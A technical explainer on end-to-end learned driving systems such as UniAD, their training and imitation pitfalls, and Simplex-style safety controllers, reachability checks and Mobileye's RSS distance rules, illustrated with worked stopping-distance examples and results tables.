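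new query = old query + Σ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here q is computed from the old query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are computed from another item i, such as a second vehicle or a patch of road. Each is a list of d numbers. The more closely kᵢ matches q, the more item i changes the query.

UniAD goes from images to a trajectory in six steps:

1. An encoder turns the camera images into a top-down grid of 200 × 200 cells, each about half a metre wide and holding 256 numbers.
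2. The tracking module uses 900 queries to look for new objects, and further queries to follow the objects it has already found. One extra query represents the car itself.
3. The mapping module finds lanes, dividers and crossings with 300 queries, so UniAD needs no stored map.
4. The motion module combines these queries and forecasts six possible paths for every road user over the next six seconds. It does the same for the car itself.
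5. The occupancy module predicts which cells each road user will fill over the next two seconds.
6. The planner takes the car's own query, adds a command (left, right or straight on), consults the grid again and outputs positions for the next three seconds.

The grid reaches 51 m in each direction. A van 60 m ahead is outside it and, at 15 m/s, would enter it about 0.6 seconds later.

UniAD still has thresholds. Its tracker discards any new detection that scores below 0.4, much as a conventional detector would. But the grid that the planner reads in step 6 can still contain traces of the object. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the tracker misses a stationary car twice and a fast-approaching one once, while the planner's attention weights are high at both cars' locations. This is a single hand-picked scene, and a high weight does not prove that the planner would have braked.

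UniAD also has a conventional part, a hand-written optimizer that moves the network's proposed trajectory away from cells that the occupancy module expects to be full, while keeping it close to the original. In an experiment, adding the optimizer cut the collision rate from 0.30% to 0.13% at one second and from 1.39% to 1.05% at three seconds, but increased the average distance from the human driver's position at one second from 0.44 m to 0.54 m. So part of even this end-to-end model's low collision rate comes from hand-written code. However, the optimizer relies on the network's own occupancy forecast, so it cannot avoid an obstacle that is missing from that forecast.

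### How planning errors reach perception

A toy network shows how a planning error can correct perception. Suppose the network estimates the distance to the van as 60w and plans to stop b metres short of it. With w = 1.033 and b = 5, it places the van at 62 m and plans to stop at 57 m. The human driver in the recording stopped at 55 m. If the loss L is the squared error, (57 − 55)² = 4, the chain rule gives

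∂L/∂w = 2 × (57 − 55) × 60 = 240

With a step size of 0.0001, training lowers w by 0.024, which reduces the estimated distance to about 60.6 m. Perception has improved even though nobody labelled the van's position.

Training adjusts b as well, though. The loss would also disappear if the planner learned to stop 7 m short of every obstacle and the distance estimate stayed wrong. A trajectory error alone does not reveal which part of the network caused it. UniAD therefore keeps a separate loss for each task and adds them up:

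L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan

Hu and colleagues first train tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, and then train all the modules together for 20. The planning error flows from the planner through the car's own query into motion forecasting, and from there into tracking and mapping. To save memory, the team froze the layers that turn images into the grid, so the error goes no further. Elluswamy describes a more complete version, with gradients that flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", in a post on X that qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*.

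Hu and colleagues compared several arrangements on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. The figures are averages over the three-second plan.

| Arrangement | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features, separate output for each task | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planner without the other tasks | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Planner with tracking, mapping and motion | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
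| All five tasks linked | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Linking the tasks clearly helped the planner but hardly changed perception. The tracking score was 0.348 when tracking was trained alone and 0.358 in the full model. The experiment does not show how much of the planner's gain came from errors passed backward between modules, because the linked modules also pass more information forward. Separating the two effects would have required training the same linked modules with the gradient blocked between them. The collision rate was also measured open-loop, with recorded road users that cannot react to the planned path.

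UniAD ran at 1.8 updates per second on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, so a car travelling at 15 m/s would cover about 8 m between updates. Tesla's system sends 36 commands a second, and Elluswamy lists predictable timing as an advantage of using a single network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions PARA-Drive as a successor to UniAD that runs modules in parallel to reach real-time speed.

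### Learning from drivers and from rewards

UniAD's planner learns mainly by imitation. Its loss is the squared distance between the planned positions and the human driver's, plus a penalty if the car's outline overlaps another road user's. The penalty also applies, with less weight, to outlines enlarged by half a metre and by a metre, which teaches the planner to leave some room.

Squared distance is a poor loss function when several different trajectories are acceptable. If half the recorded drivers move 3 m to the left to pass a van blocking the lane and the other half stay in the lane and stop behind it, the network minimizes its loss by steering 1.5 m to the left, into the van's corner. Later models such as VADv2 avoid this by assigning probabilities to many candidate trajectories.

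Imitation needs no definition of good driving, but it also gives the network no reason to drive better than the people it copies. The rewards in reinforcement learning can supply that reason. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, give a complete reward formula for each time step:

R = 1 − |v − v*|/6 − ½|e| − |Δψ| + steering term + final term

Here v is the speed in m/s, and v* is the desired speed, which drops near obstacles and red lights. The sideways error e is in metres and the heading error Δψ is in radians. An abrupt steering change subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 + v, so the penalty grows with speed. A car travelling at the desired speed of 5 m/s, 0.4 m off centre and with a heading error of 0.1, receives a reward of 0.7 for that step. If it hits something at 5 m/s, the final term is −6.

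The training program adds up the rewards that follow an action, multiplying each by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. A second network predicts this total. If the total is higher than predicted, the program makes the action more likely, but limits how much the probability changes in one update. Braking early for the van can therefore become more likely even though its reward comes seconds later.

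Lim and colleagues use learning for only part of the driving task. Their network receives the simulator's exact top-down picture instead of camera images. It chooses an acceleration and a sideways offset, and a conventional planner turns these into a smooth trajectory. On two benchmarks in the CARLA simulator, this design scored 5% and 11% higher than the best earlier drivers trained by reinforcement learning, which controlled steering and pedals directly. Lim and colleagues propose it as a teacher for end-to-end models, but the result is also evidence for keeping some conventional planning.

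The reward formula also weakens Elluswamy's argument about hand-written rules. An engineer had to set the penalty for half a metre of sideways error at a quarter of a point. Rules removed from the car's software can reappear in the reward, where they are just as hard to balance. Elluswamy confirmed that Tesla's simulator penalizes collisions, and added that either a model or explicit checks can detect them.

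Tesla's simulator is itself a neural network, trained on recordings to generate the next images for all eight cameras from the previous images and the car's action. The driving network responds to those images with a new action, which the simulator uses to generate the next set. Engineers can replay an old mistake with a new driving network or make another vehicle cut in. This is cheaper than staging the event, but a simulator trained on few recordings of skidding cars may generate unrealistic skids. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the difference between simulated and real scenes remains a problem for driving models trained in closed-loop simulation.

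### Where imitation goes wrong

Careful drivers rarely end up half out of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back. If a network makes a small steering error, it may reach a position absent from its training data, where a larger error is more likely. Suppose the chance of a first error is ε per step and the network, once off course, stays off course. Over T steps, the expected number of bad steps is about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps a second, the network would average about five bad steps in ten seconds, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately after each error.

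The classic remedy is DAgger, in which the network drives, an expert labels what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the labels are added to the training data. This works for many kinds of imitation error but takes a lot of expert time. Closed-loop reinforcement learning also exposes the network to its own mistakes, but doesn't need the expert. One example is RAD, which *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes as training in scenes built by Gaussian splatting, a way of reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from images.

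A network can also encounter conditions outside its training data when its surroundings change. In *AutoE2E* (2026), UniAD's position error after three seconds on the KITScenes dataset was about five times that of a competing model. Only the competitor had been trained on KITScenes, so the gap is a sign of unfamiliar data and does not show that UniAD is the worse design.

A network trained by imitation can also fail by learning to copy the previous action. In a minute of driving at ten decisions a second, a car might change its action only twice, to brake for the van and later to release the brake. A network that always repeats the last action would be right at 598 of the 600 steps but wrong at both steps where the action needs to change. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) also describes the "inertia problem", in which a network that receives its own speed as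 an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the robot controller analysed there, copying an input solves part of the imitation task exactly, so more data cannot eliminate the copying.

Developers have tried to make it harder for driving models to copy the car's past motion. ChauffeurNet, which learns to drive by imitation, is trained with that motion hidden at random. PrimeNet adds the prediction of a second model, which receives only one frame and so has no history to copy. But hiding the past removes information a car needs to judge how fast other road users are moving or who reached a stop sign first.

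A network can also use the car's current speed as a shortcut to predict its position. At a constant 15 m/s, a car covers 45 m in three seconds, and in routine traffic this prediction is close to correct. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s², the prediction is 9 m too far, but braking like this makes up a small part of most recordings. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) examined this problem in models such as UniAD. Networks that receive only the car's own motion and a navigation command can get competitive scores. Good scores on recorded drives are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use its cameras.

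AdaptiveAD, the model in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), has one branch that reasons from the scene and another that handles the car's own motion, so that speed cannot dominate the scene features. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* instead uses perception results to supervise the planner during training. Networks can also learn shortcuts that don't involve speed. The blogger qwagrox suggests that a network that has learned to steer around dark, shiny puddles might also swerve for a sheet of black plastic. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody has shown that a fix for one of these shortcuts works for another.

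### Learned driving without a safety layer

The arguments for learning the driving task do little to show that a learned driver needs no separate safety layer, though the two claims are often merged. Choosing between a puddle and the oncoming lane takes judgement that is hard to write down as rules, but checking whether the chosen trajectory runs into a wall does not. Autoware's roadmap calls for a single network that learns the whole driving task, followed by a "safety guardian" that compares the network's output with separate lidar and radar perception. Waymo also combines learned components with a separate check on their output.

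Kendall comes closest to rejecting a safety layer. Some people in the industry want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints or with safety guarantees", but Kendall told Sequoia Capital that such hybrids often combine the weaknesses of both approaches or just add cost and complexity. Kendall also said in the same interview that more data alone will not make the system safe, and that its architecture must be "functionally safe". That usually means the system stays safe when a component malfunctions, which is hard to achieve without independent monitoring. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a product that combines Wayve's driver with Qualcomm's chip and active safety systems. It is unclear whether those systems can overrule Wayve's driver.

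In his two talks, Elluswamy neither describes a separate safety layer nor argues against one. So as of late 2026, Tesla and Wayve clearly hold the first claim, but neither has plainly committed to the second in these statements.

People do much of the supervising, including the drivers of customers' Teslas. When Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor sat in the passenger seat. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that remote operators could also watch the cars and potentially step in. By early February 2026, some cars were carrying passengers without a monitor. A remote operator can help a stuck car but is a poor substitute for automatic emergency braking when a stopped van is seconds away.

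Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver behind the wheel. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that the city's transport authority approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial.

Human supervision also makes the safety figures harder to interpret. According to Elluswamy, Teslas travel at least twice as far between collisions with Full Self-Driving as with manual driving. In customers' cars, this compares a network supervised by an attentive person with a person driving alone. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. The figure does not measure how many collisions the supervisors prevented.

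## The case for a learned driver with a simple safety controller above it

A person who supervises a learned driver has to notice a danger and brake in time. Some engineers would give part of that job to a small conventional program that can take control from the driving network. Nobody can yet prove a large driving network safe, so they try to prove something about the program instead. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student can be erratic as long as the instructor can intervene.

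The safety proof does not depend on how the network works, so developers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. They could even use a conventional planner instead, so this position is neutral on whether planning should be learned. But the safety controller protects only against dangers that engineers have defined, and it has to intervene while there is still room to stop.

### From factory upgrades to flight control

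The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s for industrial and military computers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Running the software on three computers and following the majority did not make upgrades safer, because the two old computers outvoted a single upgraded one, and if engineers upgraded two, a bug in the new version made the system fail.

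Simplex allows the old and new software to give different commands, as long as the machine stays within safe limits. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the computer keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

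Later papers call the parts the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module. The advanced controller, here the learned driver, performs well but is unverified. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify, and in a car it might only brake. The decision module determines which controller's command takes effect in each control period.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast unverified one and a slow verified one. A small checker tests whether the fast program has put the list in order without changing any items. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program does the sorting. A steering command is harder to check because there may be no agreed correct answer. Sha's design therefore checks the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller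 could still keep the system stable from there, the command goes ahead, even if it looks odd.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex and specific to that aircraft, while a secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

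All of this fails if a bug in the complex software can corrupt the simple controller or use up its computing time. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify the isolation and the timing as well as the controller itself.

### The last moment to brake

The decision module needs an exact definition of the states from which the baseline controller can still save the vehicle. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call these states the recoverable region. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the vehicle takes action a in state s, let β(s) be the baseline controller's action, and let U be the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. The recoverable set R is the largest set for which

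s ∈ R implies f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅

So if the baseline controller takes over anywhere in R, the vehicle stays in R and never reaches an unsafe state. For a controller that only brakes, with deceleration b, a car at speed v and distance d from a stopped van is recoverable if v²/(2b) is less than d. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s needs 18.75 m to stop.

The decision module cannot wait until the van is 18.75 m away. It acts once per control period T, and until its next check the learned driver may be accelerating. It has to switch one period before the car could leave the recoverable set. In the worst case, the car accelerates at a for the whole period, covers vT + aT²/2, and then brakes from a speed of v + aT. The baseline controller must therefore take over when

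vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≥ d

With v = 15 m/s, a = 2 m/s², T = 0.1 s and b = 6 m/s², the left side is 1.5 + 0.01 + 19.25, or about 20.8 m.

If the module checked only the current state, it would leave the learned driver in control with the van 20 m away, because the car can stop in 18.75 m. If the driver then accelerated, at the next check the car would be 18.5 m from the van, moving at 15.2 m/s and needing 19.25 m to stop. Even with maximum braking, it would hit the van at 3 m/s.

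The rule interferes little with a competent driver. If the car first detects the van at 60 m and holds its speed, the learned driver has 2.6 seconds to respond before the override. If the driver brakes gently from the start, the switching distance shrinks with the speed and the override never happens.

The safety controller guarantees that the car will stop before it reaches the van, whatever the learned driver commands. This guarantee assumes that the car starts in the recoverable set, the van stays where it is, and the car is never closer to the van than its measurements indicate. It also assumes that the brakes can immediately decelerate the car at 6 m/s² or more, the car never accelerates faster than 2 m/s², and every check finishes on time. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails and the learned driver accelerates until the safety controller overrides it.

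| Failed assumption | Speed at which the car hits the van |
|---|---|
| The van is 2 m closer than measured | 4.9 m/s |
| The decision module misses one check | 4.9 m/s |
| The brakes respond 0.2 s late | 6.0 m/s |
| A wet road halves the deceleration to 3 m/s² | 10.7 m/s |

In *RSimplex*, a later paper about the braking assumption, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so a Simplex design made for the intact system may no longer work.

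The assumption about distance is harder to satisfy on a road than in the laboratory. Sha and colleagues assumed that a controller can observe the machine's state, which is reasonable for the angle of a pendulum. A car must first detect a van from sensor data, and the formula gives no protection against a van that its sensors or detectors miss.

Engineers can add margins for the other errors, but wider margins cause more false interventions. If they assume wet-road braking of 3 m/s² at all times, the switching distance grows to 40 m. On a dry road, the layer would then override a learned driver that would have started braking at 30 m with 5 m/s² and stopped 7.5 m short of the van.

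### Reachability on a one-tenth-scale car

The van problem has a one-line formula because the car moves in a straight line. With steering, walls and several obstacles, the decision module needs a more general method. Reachability analysis computes all the states that a vehicle could reach within a given time, allowing for uncertainty about its starting point and its response to commands. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the software covers it with boxes that are certain to contain it. If no box touches an obstacle, the modelled vehicle cannot hit one within that time. If a box does touch one, the danger may be real, or the box may just be too big.

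Musau and colleagues put such a check on F1/10, a model racing car at one-tenth scale. The check has to finish within a control period of 50 milliseconds:

1. Take the car's current state and assume that the learned controller's latest command stays fixed for one second.
2. Cover the states that the car could reach in that second with boxes, starting with steps of 0.1 seconds.
3. Compare the boxes with the walls and traffic cones, whose positions the software has in advance.
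4. Halve the time step, which makes the boxes tighter, and repeat until the time budget of 10 or 25 milliseconds is nearly used up.
5. If the boxes still touch something, hand the steering and throttle to a safety controller that heads for gaps between obstacles.

They tried the check with four learned controllers, none of them trained with cones. Two were networks that imitated a path-following program, one using a camera and the other lidar. The other two had learned by trial and error to drive around the track. The table shows the share of time the learned controller was in charge, with ranges covering the two time budgets. The real track had no cones.

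| Learned controller | Simulation with cones, 0.5 m/s | Simulation with cones, 1 m/s | Simulation with cones, 1.5 m/s | Real car, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, imitation | 78% | 54% | 38% | 9–10% |
| Lidar network, imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% | 14–18% |
| Lidar network, reinforcement learning | 43% | 13% | 9% | 10–13% |
| Linear lidar controller, random search | 67% | 46% | 27% | 20–24% |

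The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute each, some with cones and some without. It did not crash in any of 80 runs on the real track, but the safety controller did most of the driving there, so this is mainly evidence about the safety controller. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so a command held for a full second would often lead into a wall, and the safety controller took over even when the learned controller was about to steer away.

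Of the 93 simulated crashes, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the two imitation networks. Musau and colleagues eliminated these collisions in later runs by checking further ahead. Their check tests whether the current command leads to a crash within a second, not whether the safety controller can still prevent one. On a full-size car holding 15 m/s, a one-second check would first detect the danger 15 m from the van. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 18.75 m, so the car would hit the van at nearly 7 m/s even though the check had worked as designed.

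They acknowledge gaps in the proof. The reachability calculation has a mathematical guarantee, but nobody had verified the safety controller or the decision logic, and the software ran on ordinary Linux, which cannot guarantee that deadlines are met. On the real car, the check missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines on average. The track experiments support reachability as a practical way to detect danger on a small computer, but they do not demonstrate a complete Simplex guarantee.

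*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, adds a moving opponent. The car also computes the opponent's reachable states, assuming that the opponent keeps its speed and direction for a short time. That assumption is risky on a public road, where a driver may brake at any moment. Rules for moving traffic need to assume limits on what other drivers might do.

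### Storing a safe plan

A verified baseline controller is hard to build if it has to steer among obstacles as well as brake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for one. Its baseline controller can be a neural network and can make mistakes, because a decision module checks each plan the controller produces.

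Suppose the car is 21 m from the van at 15 m/s and the learned driver commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The baseline controller adds a stop to this command, giving the plan "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake at 6 m/s² until stopped". The decision module simulates the plan and calculates that the car needs 20.8 m to stop. It accepts and stores the plan, and the car carries out the first command.

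One period later the car is 19.5 m from the van at 15.2 m/s, and the learned driver again outputs a command to accelerate. The new plan would need 21.3 m to stop, so the decision module rejects it. The car follows the rest of the old plan, which is still in memory, and stops about 24 cm from the van.

The safety theorem depends on this procedure. The system starts with a plan that is safe forever, such as one that ends with the car standing still, and the decision module replaces it only with another plan that is safe forever. By induction, the system has a safe plan in memory at every step, no matter what either controller produces. If a check takes too long, the car follows the stored plan in the meantime, so a late check delays the car but does not endanger it.

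This design can also intervene slightly later than the switching formula allows, because Black-Box Simplex simulates the driver's actual command, while the formula assumes the worst possible acceleration. For a driver already braking at 2 m/s², the limit at 15 m/s falls from 20.8 m to 19.7 m.

A decision module that rejected everything would also satisfy the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, called transparency. They show that the learned driver keeps control at every step if three conditions hold: all its commands leave a safe way out, the baseline controller always finds a safe way out when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real components will not always meet the last two conditions, and each failure causes a false intervention.

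The decision module still needs an accurate model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulations of robots crossing a circle and groups of F-16 aircraft, where the software had a model of everything that moved. In traffic, the software would also have to predict what other people will do.

### Returning control and learning from the override

After an override, the car may be stopped behind the van that its learned driver was about to hit. Phan and colleagues point out that in early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. That is sensible for a factory after a bad upgrade, but it would leave a driverless car stuck in the lane.

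Returning control to the learned driver too early could make the car creep towards an obstacle in a series of safe jerks. In the stored-plan example, the car has stopped 24 cm from the van. Accelerating for 0.1 seconds and stopping again would take just over 1 cm, so the decision module would accept that command, and could accept it repeatedly as the car moved closer.

Designers therefore make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. The model racing car returned control once the learned controller's commands had passed 25 checks in a row, which took 1.25 seconds. *Neural Simplex Architecture* describes two other tests. One simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control if no override would occur. The other requires extra distance from every obstacle. Phan and colleagues used the second on a simulated rover with a top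 speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the baseline controller takes over when the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, and the learned controller resumes when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

The distance test does not transfer well to a car. For a car with a top speed of 15 m/s and braking of 6 m/s², the same formula means the learned driver would have to wait for about 26 m of clear space on every side. The rover can find open space because its baseline controller stops, turns in a random safe direction and drives on. A car whose baseline controller can only brake would stay behind the van until the van left or somebody intervened.

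Long waits before leaving the safe controller also slow the vehicle down. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robot had to stay with its safe controller for at least 12.45 seconds after switching to it. On a gently curving path the robot never switched and lost almost no speed, but on a square path the safe controller had to take over and the average speed fell.

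The override can also help the learned controller improve. While the baseline controller drives the rover, Phan and colleagues keep the network running. They simulate what its command would have done over one step and use the result for reinforcement learning. A command that would have triggered an override scores −20,000 points, and reaching the target scores 10,000. Every other step loses one point, plus 20 for each metre left to the target.

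The network first trained for five million steps. It then drove 10,000 runs under the safety layer, and overrides in 456 of them provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the baseline controller before, during and after this retraining, using the same 1,000 starting points each time.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
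|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command that would trigger an override | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped much less. The updates came from situations the network had handled badly, which probably explains the difference. But the 12 obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the table does not show how well the improvement would carry over to a new place.

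A related experiment on an inverted pendulum suggests a risk in training a driving network behind a safety layer. When the layer replaced dangerous commands and the network learned only from the replacements, nothing in the training discouraged the original commands, and the network gave a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs. When it received a penalty for its own dangerous commands, it gave none. However, penalties from false interventions would teach a driving network to avoid safe manoeuvres.

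### Simplex in simulated traffic

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the architecture to lane changes. Its system, Simplex-Drive, combines a driver trained by reinforcement learning with a baseline controller based on velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities at which the car would hit another vehicle if neither changed course, and the baseline controller picks a velocity outside all these sets. Chen and colleagues prove the design correct and report that, in simulations of dense traffic, it stayed safe without making the driving worse.

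This is closer to road driving than a rover among fixed obstacles is. The proof still depends on its model of how the other vehicles behave, and a simulation whose vehicles follow the same model cannot test what happens when a real driver does something else.

Driving also involves more than avoiding collisions. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) corrupted high-level commands in a highway simulator so that the car would skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its travel budget. They compared several monitors, including one adapted from Simplex-Drive, over 108 runs each.

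| Monitor | Missions completed | Rate of detecting mission faults | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Adapted from Simplex-Drive | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Tsai and Hariri's | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The adapted monitor prevented collisions, as intended, but a car can enter a closed street without being about to hit anything. Tsai and Hariri's monitor also predicts whether the car can still complete its mission. They designed both the faults and the monitor meant to detect them, so the results do not indicate how often a real learned driver would make such mistakes. The results do show that each extra protection requires someone to define the situation, such as a closed street, and give the safety layer the data to recognize it, which makes the layer less simple.

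### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, software the chipmaker supplies to carmakers, is the best-known commercial system similar to Simplex. An end-to-end model does the main driving, while a conventional driving stack runs beside it to provide what NVIDIA says are redundancy and safety guardrails. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described an evaluator that lets the end-to-end model drive when its confidence in that model is high and otherwise switches to the conventional stack.

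That account explains the general idea of the arbitration but doesn't give the switching condition. To check it, an engineer would need to know how the evaluator measures confidence, how much stopping distance remains when it switches, and when the end-to-end model gets control back. Nvidia's *Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* instead describes the process for evaluating a vehicle's safety. It puts human fatality rates at one per 1 million to 10 million hours of driving, and uses a target about ten times stricter to illustrate how much evaluation a driverless car needs. That target applies to the whole vehicle and is not evidence that the switch between its stacks works. The claim that the second stack makes the car safer remains an assertion until Nvidia publishes the switching rule or results with and without the second stack.

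A model's confidence also does not measure whether the car can still recover. The model can have high confidence that the lane is clear when it is not, and a drop in confidence 15 m from the van comes too late for a car that needs 18.75 m to stop. Under the Simplex rule, the car would brake at 20.8 m regardless of the model's confidence, provided it had measured the distance correctly.

A conventional stack that can drive through a city can pull over or steer around the van, but it is much larger than a program that only brakes and much harder to verify. DRIVE AV resembles the Boeing 777 more than the pendulum, because trust in its second controller has to come largely from experience.

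## Rules that define when the safety layer must act

The stopped van is an easy case for a safety controller because it stays where it is. In most traffic, a car follows moving vehicles, and the safe distance depends on what the driver ahead might do. If that driver could stop instantly, the car would always have to leave its full stopping distance. People follow much more closely because they expect the car ahead to need some road to stop as well. To do the same, a safety layer needs a figure for how much road that is.

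Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to write such expectations down. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the "duty of care" in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and turns it into five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. It then expresses each rule as formulas that a computer can check.

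### The following distance

For the first rule, suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car's software takes time ρ to react, and in the worst case the car accelerates during that time. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, a be the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_r be the minimum braking it will apply, and b_f be the front car's maximum braking.

1. During the reaction time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
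2. It then brakes to a stop over a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r).
3. The front car covers v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 s and covers 10.25 m before it brakes. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 m. If engineers assume that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 m to stop, and the safe distance is 40.4 m. If they assume 6 m/s², it needs another 36.75 m, and the safe distance is 22.0 m.

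Suppose they choose 6 m/s² and the car keeps exactly 22.0 m, but rain limits its braking to 4 m/s². When the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at 12 m/s. If instead the rear car's brakes work as assumed but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car hits it at nearly 8 m/s. In both cases the software applied the formula correctly. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions do, and a more rigorous proof would not change that. *Slow Down, Move Over*, for instance, describes a 2023 proof in a theorem prover that cars following the RSS distance rule never collide. The proof is sound, but the theorem prover cannot check whether a wet road has reduced a car's braking below the assumed value.

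Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated that the required following distance for two cars at 25 m/s ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on what they assumed about each car's braking. The largest figure combines a follower on ice with a leader on a good surface. Besides the weather, the factors they list are overheated or worn brakes, tyre pressure, slopes, and a leader whose owner has fitted better tyres. Curves also reduce the braking available, because tyres use the same grip for turning and braking. On a bend of 35 m radius, a car at 15 m/s uses 6.4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If its tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total, only about 4.8 m/s² is left for braking.

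Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula itself. Its proof assumes that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one, so that the cars are closest when both have stopped. For a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², behind a lorry at 20 m/s that can brake at only 3 m/s², the formula gives 8.6 m with the same reaction time and acceleration as before. But the car is still going much faster than the lorry when it starts braking, so it needs 21 m to avoid hitting the lorry while both are moving. The researchers added a second formula for such cases. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed one of the three researchers.

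### Responding to other road users

When the distance becomes too short, RSS prescribes a "proper response". During the reaction time, the rear car may drive in any way that stays within the acceleration limit. It must then brake at b_r or more until the distance is safe again. The proof that this prevents collisions uses induction, similar to the proof for stored plans in Black-Box Simplex. The distance must become unsafe before a collision can occur, and from that moment the proper response prevents the collision. The car then either returns to a safe distance or stops, and the same reasoning applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

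Sideways distances work in a similar way. Each car may drift towards the other during the reaction time and must then stop drifting. Suppose two cars are each drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, and each can speed up sideways at 0.2 m/s² and slow down at 0.8 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.5 s, each needs half a metre, so they need 1 m between them plus a small margin for normal wobble. A situation counts as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so two cars may drive side by side. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car brakes if it has come too close from behind, while cars that have drifted together steer apart or straighten up. These rules require the software to know where the lanes are, and Mobileye acknowledges that lane geometry has "profound implications on RSS decisions".

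At a junction, the car with priority may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering its path. A green light gives a car priority but does not permit it to hit somebody, so it must brake, if there is room, for a car that has run a red light and is stuck in the junction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat pedestrians the same way, with different numbers. Someone standing on a residential street might take half a second to react and then speed up and slow down at 2 m/s², so cars must be able to stay out of a circle of 50 cm radius around that person.

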